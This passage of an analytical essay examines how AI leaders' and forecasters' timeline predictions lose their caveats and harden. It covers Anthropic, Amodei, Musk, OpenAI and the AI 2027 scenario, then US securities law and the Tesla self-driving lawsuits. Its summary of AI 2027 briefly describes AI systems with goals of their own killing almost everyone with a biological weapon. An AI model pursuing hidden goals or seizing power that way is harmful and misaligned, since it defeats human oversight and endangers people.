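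OpenAI will find it harder to meet the 2028 goal by defining it generously, because Pachocki described a system that completes larger projects "autonomously", and one that needs help with most day-long tasks would clearly fall short. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. Gear Live suggests ignoring the usage figures and watching whether better models arrive faster than before. Outsiders can see this, although a safety pause could delay a release even if the research behind it had sped up.

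### Three versions of Anthropic's date

In recommendations for a national AI plan sent to the White House on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined powerful AI as systems that can match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in every way a remote worker can, work alone for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and other machines through digital connections.

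Anthropic's summary on its website said instead that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". "We expect" implies that arrival by then is more likely than not, whereas someone who thinks a technology has only a 15% chance of arriving by a date can truthfully say that it could come as soon as then. The summary also narrowed "2027" to "early 2027", which excluded most of that year.

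Anthropic credited this expectation to Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, Amodei suggested in the essay that such AI could emerge as early as 2026 and cautioned that it could take "much longer". Within five months, Anthropic itself, rather than journalists, had turned the earliest plausible date into an expected one.

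Anthropic was asking the government to act quickly on tighter chip export controls, security tests for AI models, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027 and wider use of AI in government. An early date makes all of these requests more urgent, and Anthropic stood to gain directly from more electricity and more government customers. But the security tests would also have applied to its own models, so commercial interest doesn't explain the whole list. The submission opened with an even firmer sentence, "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029.

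Amodei gave a third version four days later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said if existing trends continued for "another two years, three years, maybe four years", there would be AI models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent" and said progress might stop instead, in which case people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me".

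If he meant a 75% chance within four years, the chance by early 2027 had to be lower. Dividing the 75% equally between arrival in about two, three and four years, for illustration, would make the chance by March 2027 about 25%, which fits "could emerge as soon as" but not "we expect". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found the same ambiguity across Anthropic's statements, some of which sounded like more than 50% and others like a substantial chance of perhaps 25%. Redwood also noted that Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

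In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but might also be "considerably further out". He introduced this as something he had already written in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and repeated that essay's definition of powerful AI. But the older essay allowed for arrival in 2026, whereas one to two years from January 2026 is early 2027 to early 2028. The earliest plausible date was now about a year later, though still about the same distance away as when he wrote the older essay.

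This need not count against Amodei, because the forecaster in the invented table at the beginning also had to move the most likely year later each time a year passed without X. But that forecaster could point to published probabilities, while Amodei's phrase "as I wrote" makes it hard for readers to notice that anything has changed.

Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei predicted in the same essay that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two ...", and said this might be his "most explicit prediction yet". The report left out the essay's qualifiers "could" and "considerably further out", which made the prediction sound more definite than it was.

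At the start of December 2026, the forecast is still open. The period given in Anthropic's web summary has begun and has some months left, and the summary was still online, unchanged, in late November. In the formal submission, the period runs until the end of 2027, and even a much later arrival would not strictly refute "as soon as". Redwood Research has proposed a stricter test. Some independent forecasters have moved closer to Anthropic's view. Lifland's group, for example, forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, although that is a narrower milestone than powerful AI.

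Amodei's case for regulation has also come to depend less on a date. In a June 2026 essay, he argued for binding rules because "the risks are clearly here", an argument that doesn't require him to predict when future dangers will arrive.

### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made a more easily checked forecast at the same Council on Foreign Relations event, when the interviewer asked about jobs. He said of AI writing 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code". Programmers, he said, would still have to decide what to build and judge whether a design was secure.

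Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code, reporting that AI would soon be writing "90% of all the code produced", and dropped his "I think". Entrepreneur said that AI would write "every line of code within the next year". Both articles then quoted Amodei's sentence about twelve months with its "may" intact, but the reporters' own summaries, where most people would get the news, left out the uncertainty.

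The three-to-six-month window ended in September 2025. In October, Amodei made a remark to Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that journalists summarized as AI writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* considered the summary reasonable but doubted that the claim was true, even if the original forecast was charitably read as being about Anthropic alone. By late January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products.

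If Axios was right and Redwood's doubts were justified, Anthropic reached 90% between one and five months late. That is a fairly small error for such a large change in how programmers work, but Anthropic makes AI coding tools and was likely to get there before most companies. Amodei's forecast failed if it referred to all the code in the world by September 2025. His later claim concerned much less code than his original words suggested. His twelve-month forecast can't be wrong in the same way, because he said only that it "may" happen.

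The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much faster people work. Software engineers on Reddit reported spending about half or more of their time coding, according to Entrepreneur. If coding takes exactly half of an engineer's time and AI does 90% of it instantly, the same work takes 55% of the original time, so the engineer can do about 1.8 times as much (1 / 0.55). In late 2025, according to Redwood, Anthropic's employees reported that its AI was speeding them up by only 20% to 40%, although it was probably writing most of the code they kept. Checking and correcting that code may have taken up some of the time they saved. So even if AI had written 90% of code by the forecast date, employers could have inferred less about jobs from that than the headlines suggested.

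### Musk's moving date

In April 2024 Musk gave an interview, livestreamed on X, to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. His "guess" was that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (2025). He reasoned that the amount of computing hardware for AI was growing at least tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months, while software was also improving.

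Growing tenfold a year, the hardware would increase about 46-fold in the twenty months to the end of 2025 (10^(20/12) ≈ 46). Musk gave no reason to think this was the amount needed to outdo every human, and he did not define "smarter".

Fortune (2024) kept the words "guess" and "probably" when it quoted the forecast. It also warned that Musk's forecasts were often premature, especially for products he was trying to sell. He had long said that self-driving Teslas were coming soon, and the Cybertruck had come out more than two years later than he had predicted. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, offered to bet Musk $1 million that the AI forecast was wrong. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor then offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Musk did not take it.

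In January 2026, a few weeks after the date had passed, Musk spoke to Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to NDTV, he said that AI "smarter than any human" might arrive by the end of 2026, and would arrive "no later than next year". He thereby conceded that it had not arrived in 2025.

News outlets differed in how they reported Musk's forecast at Davos in 2026. Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026) quoted him as saying "Definitely by next year", while NDTV's *Davos 2026* reported him as saying that AI was "already" smarter than any individual human. PPC Land gave his dates correctly but described them as an acceleration from earlier industry forecasts, although they were at least a year later than Musk's own earlier forecast.

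On 31 August Musk wrote on X that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, by which he meant anything that did not require "shaping atoms". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complained that Musk had "quietly" pushed his earlier date back by two years. Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, reported that three weeks later Musk said AI would surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. Musk was responding to a 2021 forecast, reposted by the AI researcher François Chollet, that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within ten to twenty years. He called that forecast too conservative.

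| When Musk spoke | What AI would do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | Probably around the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | Possibly the end of 2026, no later than 2027 |
| 31 August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | The end of 2027 |
| September 2026 | Surpass people in every field | The end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

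Marcus is not quite fair in treating Musk's 2024 and August 2026 statements as the same prediction with a new date. The August version leaves out physical work but requires superhuman performance at every digital task, and an AI could be smarter than any human without achieving that. The August prediction also fits the outer limit Musk gave in January. Marcus's main complaint still holds, because Musk's August post does not mention the date that had passed.

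Musk's language also became firmer. In 2024 he was guessing, but by August 2026 he was saying that AI "will be able to" do these things. AI had improved a great deal in between, so he had good reason to be more confident about the following sixteen months than about the twenty months after April 2024. But he did not explain why his first forecast had failed, so observers can't tell how much of his new confidence comes from that progress.

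Marcus thinks Musk makes these predictions to raise the share prices of his companies, and points out that the errors are all in the same direction. An unusually strong planning fallacy would produce the same pattern, and Marcus himself remarks on how sincere Musk sounds. Musk's refusal of the bet doesn't show which explanation is right, because a million dollars is a trivial sum to him and he had little reason to accept even if he believed his predictions.

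Marcus also blames reporters, who he says usually repeat a chief executive's claims without looking up the earlier predictions. He names a few exceptions, including Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*. Fortune's warning in 2024 was another exception. Readers of a report that leaves out Musk's first date are like the participants in Sah and her colleagues' experiment who received no feedback. Musk's August post had more than 1.5 million views within a few days.

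### Defining success and moving the date

Unlike the other two, OpenAI named a month and reported back in the first week of that month. But its announcement is less informative because the company wrote its own definition. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had a 50% chance of having a real AI research intern by September. It would announce success 95% of the time if it had one, and 60% of the time if it had fallen a little short, because it could read its definition generously. After an announcement of success, the chance that the intern is real would be 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.30), or about 61%. If an independent judge reduced the 60% to 10%, that chance would be about 90%.

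Anthropic's forecast is easier to check this way. The company published a demanding definition of powerful AI well before the date, so it can't easily declare success with a weaker system. But it left the probability unclear, and it can answer a critic in 2027 by pointing to the word "could". Musk left "smarter" undefined, and his later forecasts use different words, so he could dispute a failure or declare success under almost any definition.

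A date hardens when it loses its uncertainty and becomes difficult to change. Reporters removed the uncertainty from all three leaders' dates, but it is much less clear that the dates became difficult to change. Musk has replaced his more than once and still attracts a large audience. Amodei's earliest date slipped by about a year, and Fortune described the result as unusually explicit. OpenAI has not yet had to admit missing either of its dates. March 2028 is probably the harder one for it to move, because it presented its $1.4 trillion of commitments alongside that research plan, and its suppliers and investors have made their own plans.

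The leaders also seem more willing to point out a change when the new date is earlier. Marcus quotes Altman as saying in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not expected to be on a short path to superintelligence, and "now I think it may happen". Musk openly told Chollet that a forecast of ten to twenty years was too slow. When their own dates slipped, Musk did not mention his old date in August, and Amodei presented his new wording as something he had written before. Three speakers are too few to establish a rule, and Lifland has published his reasons for moving his forecast in both directions, though he was not trying to finance a data centre.

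## How AI 2027 came to be read as a prediction for 2027

*AI 2027* discussed the uncertainty in its forecast far more than Altman, Amodei or Musk did in theirs, but other people still turned 2027 into a deadline.

Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that automates programming in early 2027. China steals the model. OpenBrain's AI then speeds up the company's research so much that within about a year it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the race with China continues, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be safe. So 2027 is the year AI overtakes people, three years before the biological attack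 in the first ending.

### A year that slipped before publication

When Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved it to 2028. He said the main reason was an argument by Lifland and another forecaster about the gap between doing well on tests and doing real research.

The scenario kept its 2027 dates. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, explained in the launch post on Astral Codex Ten that the dates stayed because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year "and because it would be annoying to change". Lifland gave the second reason on AXRP, saying that the team could easily adjust its figures for computing power, but moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

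The date hardened in an ordinary way. The authors had spent a year building a plot around 2027, though no investor or rival was holding them to it. Moving the date would have meant spending time on rewriting, and the benefit would have been a story set in the median year instead of the most likely one. Keeping 2027 was defensible, since Lifland says everyone on the team considered it one of the most likely years or close to it.

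Alexander subtitled the launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast. He also hoped it would make the team's "3-5 year timeline" feel plausible. Counted from April 2025, even the short end of that range is April 2028, after the year in the title.

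Readers who went straight to the scenario's website learned less. Its introduction called the story the authors' "best guess" and "one of many possible futures", and said their goal was predictive accuracy. The authors published probability distributions in a supplement, but they did not add the sentence explaining that 2027 was their modal year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer", until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

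### Choosing the title

The year also came from a promise Kokotajlo made in 2021. He had written *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that held up well, and said he would write a sequel about 2027 and beyond. He later described *AI 2027* as more or less keeping that promise. In the team's survey to choose a title, his first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". After talking with others, he had become convinced that the title should be short and contain "27". In hindsight, he thinks only his third choice would have been a better title than the one they used, and even that option came with the web address superintelligence2027.com.

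A veteran writer on AI risk, whom the team had interviewed for advice early in the project, complained after publication that the title sacrificed the authors' credibility "come 2027" for a short-term gain. The writer had not objected earlier because they expected that objecting would make no difference. The team replied that it probably would have picked another title if someone had complained in time.

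Other people defended the title. One thought no alternative would have attracted as much attention. Another pointed out that only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe what superintelligence is like, so "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a poor description. A third argued that the exact year hardly mattered. If AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the authors, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism. That may prove true in 2028, but newspapers were already holding the title against the authors in January 2026.

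The team tried to avoid seeming too certain about the plot, but didn't take the same precaution with the date. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote two endings partly because a single ending might make people think they were more confident in it than they were.

No one can say how much the title helped *AI 2027* attract readers. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but he might have read it under another title too. The team's later work, *AI 2040*, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, so the year in its title is a goal. Someone who knew only the two titles might think the team had moved its forecast by thirteen years.

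### What Kokotajlo actually forecast

In January 2026 Lifland compiled a history of his and Kokotajlo's median forecasts, which the AI Futures Project published with sources. The table gives Kokotajlo's medians, with later figures from the group's updates. AGI here means AI at the level of top human experts. An automated coder is a lesser milestone, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

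| When Kokotajlo gave the forecast | Median for AGI | Median for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| August 2021 | 2029 | |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 | |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2028 |
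| August 2026 | | November 2027 |

The earliest entries are rough. Lifland worked out the 2018 figure from Kokotajlo's 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", which might not coincide with AGI. Still, Kokotajlo brought his median forward by about 43 years between 2018 and the end of 2022, before he was well known, which was a much larger change than the one that made the news.

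It followed a new forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the models published with the scenario, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. Both men adjust a model's output before giving their own forecasts, and those forecasts moved less than the models' results did.

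By April 2026 the forecasts were moving back toward earlier dates. AI systems had been completing longer programming tasks than the AI Futures Project expected. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of task they could manage was doubling every four months, and Lifland every four and a half, where both had previously said five and a half. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would have to complete with 80% reliability, from three years of a person's work to one. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), so at four months per doubling, this change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

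In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that an automated coder would make them twenty times as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take the gain about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. After combining this with other methods and his own judgment, Kokotajlo settled on a median of November 2027, with an 80% chance that the date would fall between January 2027 and April 2030.

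The largest revision came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup so soon. The speedup was the main evidence for their new forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of that year ranged from 35% to 65%.

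### The wrong comparison

News coverage of the new model began around the turn of the year. A *Guardian* article, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", but it described *AI 2027* as a scenario that "envisions" a superintelligence destroying humanity. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) changed "envisions" to "predicted" and called the forecast a deadline. Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) went furthest, reporting that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, nobody dies from an AI takeover that year, and humanity survives in one of the endings.

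In its January correction, the AI Futures Project listed three kinds of error. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the authors' old modal year with their new medians. Several also attributed to Kokotajlo the default dates on the model's website, which came from Lifland's assumptions.

Mixing modes and medians exaggerated the change. The next table uses the January 2026 figures, including the modal year of 2028 from the distribution Ord discussed. It counts a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as Lifland did.

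| What is compared | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal year with modal year | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Old modal year with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3½ years |

The reporters were right that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, though they could have found the correct median in the launch post. But the authors accepted some of the blame, acknowledging that the comparison was "tricky" because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions by default and published the full history of both men's forecasts.

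The correction did not reach everyone. On 12 October 2026, nine months later, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had changed his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Voss wrote that the scenario "gave AGI a deadline" and that Kokotajlo had now moved it. Both years were wrong. His median had been 2028 when the scenario was published and December 2030 in January, and 2034 was the date Inc had given for superintelligence. The article was also out of date, because Kokotajlo had shortened his timelines in both April and August, and his median for an automated coder was back in 2027.

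### The case against the model

Some critics thought the authors' numbers were the problem. In mid-2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the models behind the scenario's dates. One model extrapolated METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI system completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. The model's result depended heavily on whether the time horizon would keep doubling at a steady pace or each doubling would come sooner than the last.

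Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes six months. At a steady pace, ten doublings take 60 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first ten take about 39 months and all later doublings fit into the next 21, so the time horizon becomes infinite after five years. A modeller who assumes this kind of acceleration will get an early date almost regardless of how capable today's systems are.

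According to titotal, the authors had very little evidence for that assumption and chose their curve arbitrarily. Someone who sets so many numbers by judgment can produce a curve that fits almost any story. titotal also showed that a graph the team had shared on social media did not match its model's typical output.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded several of these points. He agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, apologised for the graph, dropped one of the arguments for acceleration and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He still thought the model was the least bad available and that AI might well surpass human programmers by the end of 2027. A revised version of the model gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for that milestone, with a 25% to 40% chance of reaching it by the end of 2027. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not change the team's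 overall median much, then edited his reply to say it plausibly would. In July 2025 he moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

One defender argued that the authors had used the model to check that a story they already found plausible did not contradict known trends, not to derive their beliefs. This seems a fair account of how people write scenarios, and Lifland said he had deliberately kept his own forecast later than the model's. But it does not answer the complaint about presentation, because much of the calculation rested on hunches, and people tend to trust a calculation more than a hunch.

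Lifland admitted that the team had not stated this prominently. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because he feared that general readers might conclude the forecast was useless, when he thought it was quite informative. He acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning. Gaertig and Simmons's experiments suggest that his fear may have been exaggerated.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project itself was saying that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including strong disagreement about acceleration. Three months later, the replacement model's forecasts turned out to have been much too slow. The team's models were fragile, as titotal had argued, but fragile models can predict progress that is too slow as well as too fast.

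### Whether the date became a commitment

The authors changed their minds often and in public. Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI later three times in the nine months after publication, and then moved it earlier. The group subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and explained which evidence had prompted each of the 2026 changes. In November 2025 they said publicly that 2030 was a better guess, which suggests that their reputations did not depend on 2027.

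Revising the date meant that the team had to correct newspapers and rewrite parts of its website, and Inc accused them of "going back on their predictions". *my ai predictions for 2027* pictures its author sipping eggnog at Christmas 2027 and gloating about having been right. A reply from the team's side pointed out that all the scenario's authors also expected its events to take longer. None of this shows that the team lost funding or influence, and Vance's reading of the scenario and the attention given to *AI 2040* suggest that it kept a good deal of attention and access.

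The title probably made the misreading more likely, since reporters mistook the year in it for the old forecast. But it cannot be the only cause, because reporters also dropped Altman's and Amodei's caveats, and no title led them to do that.

Well-informed people did the same. In November 2026 Tadepalli summed up the range of 35% to 65% as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". Patel (2026) wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". In the interview, Kokotajlo had said the full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027", and might come in 2028 or 2029. He also corrected Patel's suggestion that he thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years.

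The authors were not always careful themselves. They titled their November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which was much firmer than their probabilities. "After all" also suggests that they had predicted 2027 from the start, which they had denied in January. Mowshowitz, who put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, warned that some people were now treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

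It is harder to tell whether publishing the year affected what the authors believed. They acknowledged in August that they might have chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Kokotajlo also adjusts his forecasts by comparing real progress with the scenario's pace. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first put progress at about 65% of that pace, and later at 75%. In August this adjustment moved his forecast for an automated coder by only one month. The November change was much larger, but METR's estimate explains it well enough without assuming any wish to keep the title's date plausible.

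If AI does take over AI research in 2027, people will probably remember AI 2027 as a correct prediction and credit its authors for it, although none of them had a median forecast of 2027 when they published the scenario.

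## Dates in securities law and contracts

In the earlier example, the best date for the speaker to choose depended on the penalty for missing it. A lawsuit or contract can make that penalty financial. Helion, for instance, faces a financial penalty if it fails to supply Microsoft with fusion power. Investors who relied on a forecast can also sue companies that sell shares in the United States, although a missed date alone gives them very little basis for a claim.

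### What an investor has to prove

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers false or misleading statements connected with buying or selling shares. An investor who sues under it must show that the statement was about something important, that they relied on it, and that it caused them a loss. They must also show scienter, meaning that the speaker intended to deceive or was extremely reckless.

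A statement must also have been false or misleading when the speaker made it. If a chief executive says in January that a product will be ready by December, and it isn't, the investor has to show what the chief executive knew or believed in January. An opinion, such as "I think we'll have it by December", is even harder to challenge. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the investor must show that the speaker didn't believe the opinion, that it contained a false fact, or that it misled people by leaving out facts about its basis.

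The best evidence of whether a company believed its predicted date is usually inside the company. But under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, an investor must state facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter at the start of the case, and normally can't demand the company's documents until a judge lets the case proceed. Investors therefore rely on former employees, leaks and what the company has told regulators.

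The same act created the safe harbor, which protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, including projections, plans and objectives. A company can qualify by labelling the statement as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. Even without those cautions, the investor loses unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treats these two routes as separate, so adequate cautions can protect a company that announced a date the speaker privately doubted.

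The cautions can be separate from the date. An executive who gives a forecast aloud can say that results may differ materially and refer listeners to a written document for the reasons, which is why investor calls open with a legal recital. Someone who later watches a short clip hears the date without the recital, so a date can lose its caveats even if no reporter removes them.

The safe harbor can protect a production goal that a company misses, as a case against Tesla shows. In 2017 Tesla said it would be able to produce 5,000 Model 3 cars a week, and investors sued when it fell behind. According to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*, the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that such a goal qualifies for the safe harbor if the company adds meaningful cautions. Factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but the judges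 held that internal disagreement did not by itself establish scienter. Tesla reached the goal in mid-2018, about six months late.

A company can also escape liability by being vague, even if it includes no cautionary language. Courts call a statement puffery if it is too vague or promotional for an investor to rely on. "We're making incredible progress on autonomy" would probably qualify, while "a million driverless taxis next year" is specific enough to check.

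Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbor, so a company selling shares to the public for the first time has less protection. A separate law lets buyers of those shares recover money from the company for a false statement in its registration documents without proving scienter. The company can still argue that its forecast was an honest opinion or that specific warnings kept it from being misleading.

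Private companies can't use the safe harbor either, because it covers only companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic was private when it gave the White House its date for powerful AI, and so was OpenAI when it announced its research goals. Rule 10b-5 still applies when private companies sell shares, but they have fewer investors, who can question the founders directly, and no daily share price to show how much a missed date cost. Elizabeth Holmes went to prison for defrauding investors in a private company, Theranos, though the case against her centred on what its blood-testing machines could already do, not on when they would be ready.

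| Where the forecast appears | Safe harbor | Must an investor prove scienter? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statement by a listed company | Yes | Yes |
| Registration documents for an initial public offering | No | Not to recover from the company |
| Private company's pitch to investors | No | Yes, under Rule 10b-5 |

### Ten years of self-driving dates

Musk has been giving dates for self-driving Teslas since at least 2015. The table lists some of the best known.

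| When Musk spoke | What he predicted | By when |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | In about two years |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | The end of 2017 |
| February 2019 | A car that could collect its owner from a car park and drive the whole journey without intervention | The end of 2019 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) | 2020 |
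| July 2020 | The basic functions of a car that can drive itself anywhere | The end of 2020 |
| January 2021 | A car that drives itself more reliably than a human | The end of 2021 |
| January 2022 | Self-driving that is safer than a human | The end of 2022 |
| January 2025 | A paid driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas | June 2025 |
| July 2025 | Driverless taxis for perhaps half the US population | The end of 2025 |

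Tesla missed every date up to 2022. It started the Austin service in June 2025, but with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car. At the end of that year, it offered rides only around Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, far short of half the population.

Musk often sounded very sure. He said he was "certain" of the February 2019 prediction, and in January 2022 he said he would be "shocked" if Tesla failed. "I would be shocked" sounds firmer than "I think", but both phrases report what the speaker believes, so a court could treat either as an opinion.

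Investors sued in February 2023 over statements Tesla and Musk had made since 2019, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case in September 2024. She found that the safe harbor protected some of the statements and that most of the others were too general or had not been false when made, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Shareholder Lawsuit Against Tesla, Musk Over Self-Driving Promises* (2024) reported that she also thought the nearly $34 billion Musk had made by selling Tesla shares did not show that he was cashing out at other shareholders' expense. The investors could have rewritten their complaint but appealed instead, according to *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*.

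The investors lost again in December 2025, on narrower grounds. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three Ninth Circuit judges considered eight statements about when Teslas would drive themselves. They found that at least four were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not shown any of the eight to be false. In their view, the investors had not adequately claimed that Musk privately thought his dates for full autonomy were impossible to meet. Taken literally, that standard is very easy for a speaker to satisfy, because someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of meeting a date believes it is possible.

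The investors' best evidence was probably what Tesla had told California's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020 and early 2021. Tesla had been noncommittal about reaching full autonomy by the end of the year, and had said that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". The judges said that later letters could not prove earlier statements false, and that Tesla had never told the regulator the timeline was impossible. People often forecast by extrapolating from recent progress, and such a forecast can be sincere even when it is badly wrong.

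The Ninth Circuit also found no strong inference of scienter. Tesla had repeatedly warned investors that the technology might take longer than planned, and the judges thought these warnings made deceit less likely. They also noted that Musk had sold his shares after the bad news came out and needed cash to buy Twitter. They didn't have to decide whether the safe harbor applied. Tesla's 2018 settlement with the SEC would have complicated that question, because a company can lose the safe harbor's protection for three years after certain antifraud orders.

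The decision isn't binding precedent, and the same judges refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, January 2026). The decision doesn't establish that Musk believed his dates. The case ended before the investors could demand his internal messages, so no court has weighed the evidence that would show whether he did.

Tesla's customers have got further in court. Thomas LoSavio and other owners who paid for a "Full Self-Driving" package sued, citing Musk's prediction of a cross-country drive by the end of 2017 (Top Class Actions, 2025). The court dismissed their claims for breach of warranty but let them pursue claims for fraud and negligence (*class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, 2025). In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed many Californian buyers to sue together (*In re Tesla Advanced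 Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, 2025).

These customers can base their case on a claim about hardware rather than a predicted date. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that from October 2016 to August 2024, Tesla's website said its cars had the hardware they needed for full self-driving, and that thousands of people probably saw this. That claim was either true or false when Tesla made it, whereas a prediction for 2017 could be honest and still turn out wrong. Tesla maintains that the hardware is adequate and that it is still developing the software. The safe harbor covers only securities claims, and the customers are suing mainly under California's consumer protection laws.

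Judge Lin has not decided whether Tesla misled anyone. She paused the case in January 2026 so that Tesla could appeal the decision allowing a group lawsuit (Mealey's, *Tesla 'Self-Driving' Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal*, 2026). In April, LoSavio's lawyers were still contesting that appeal (Mealey's, *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair 'Self-Driving' Claims*, 2026). The oldest claims in the case are now about ten years old.

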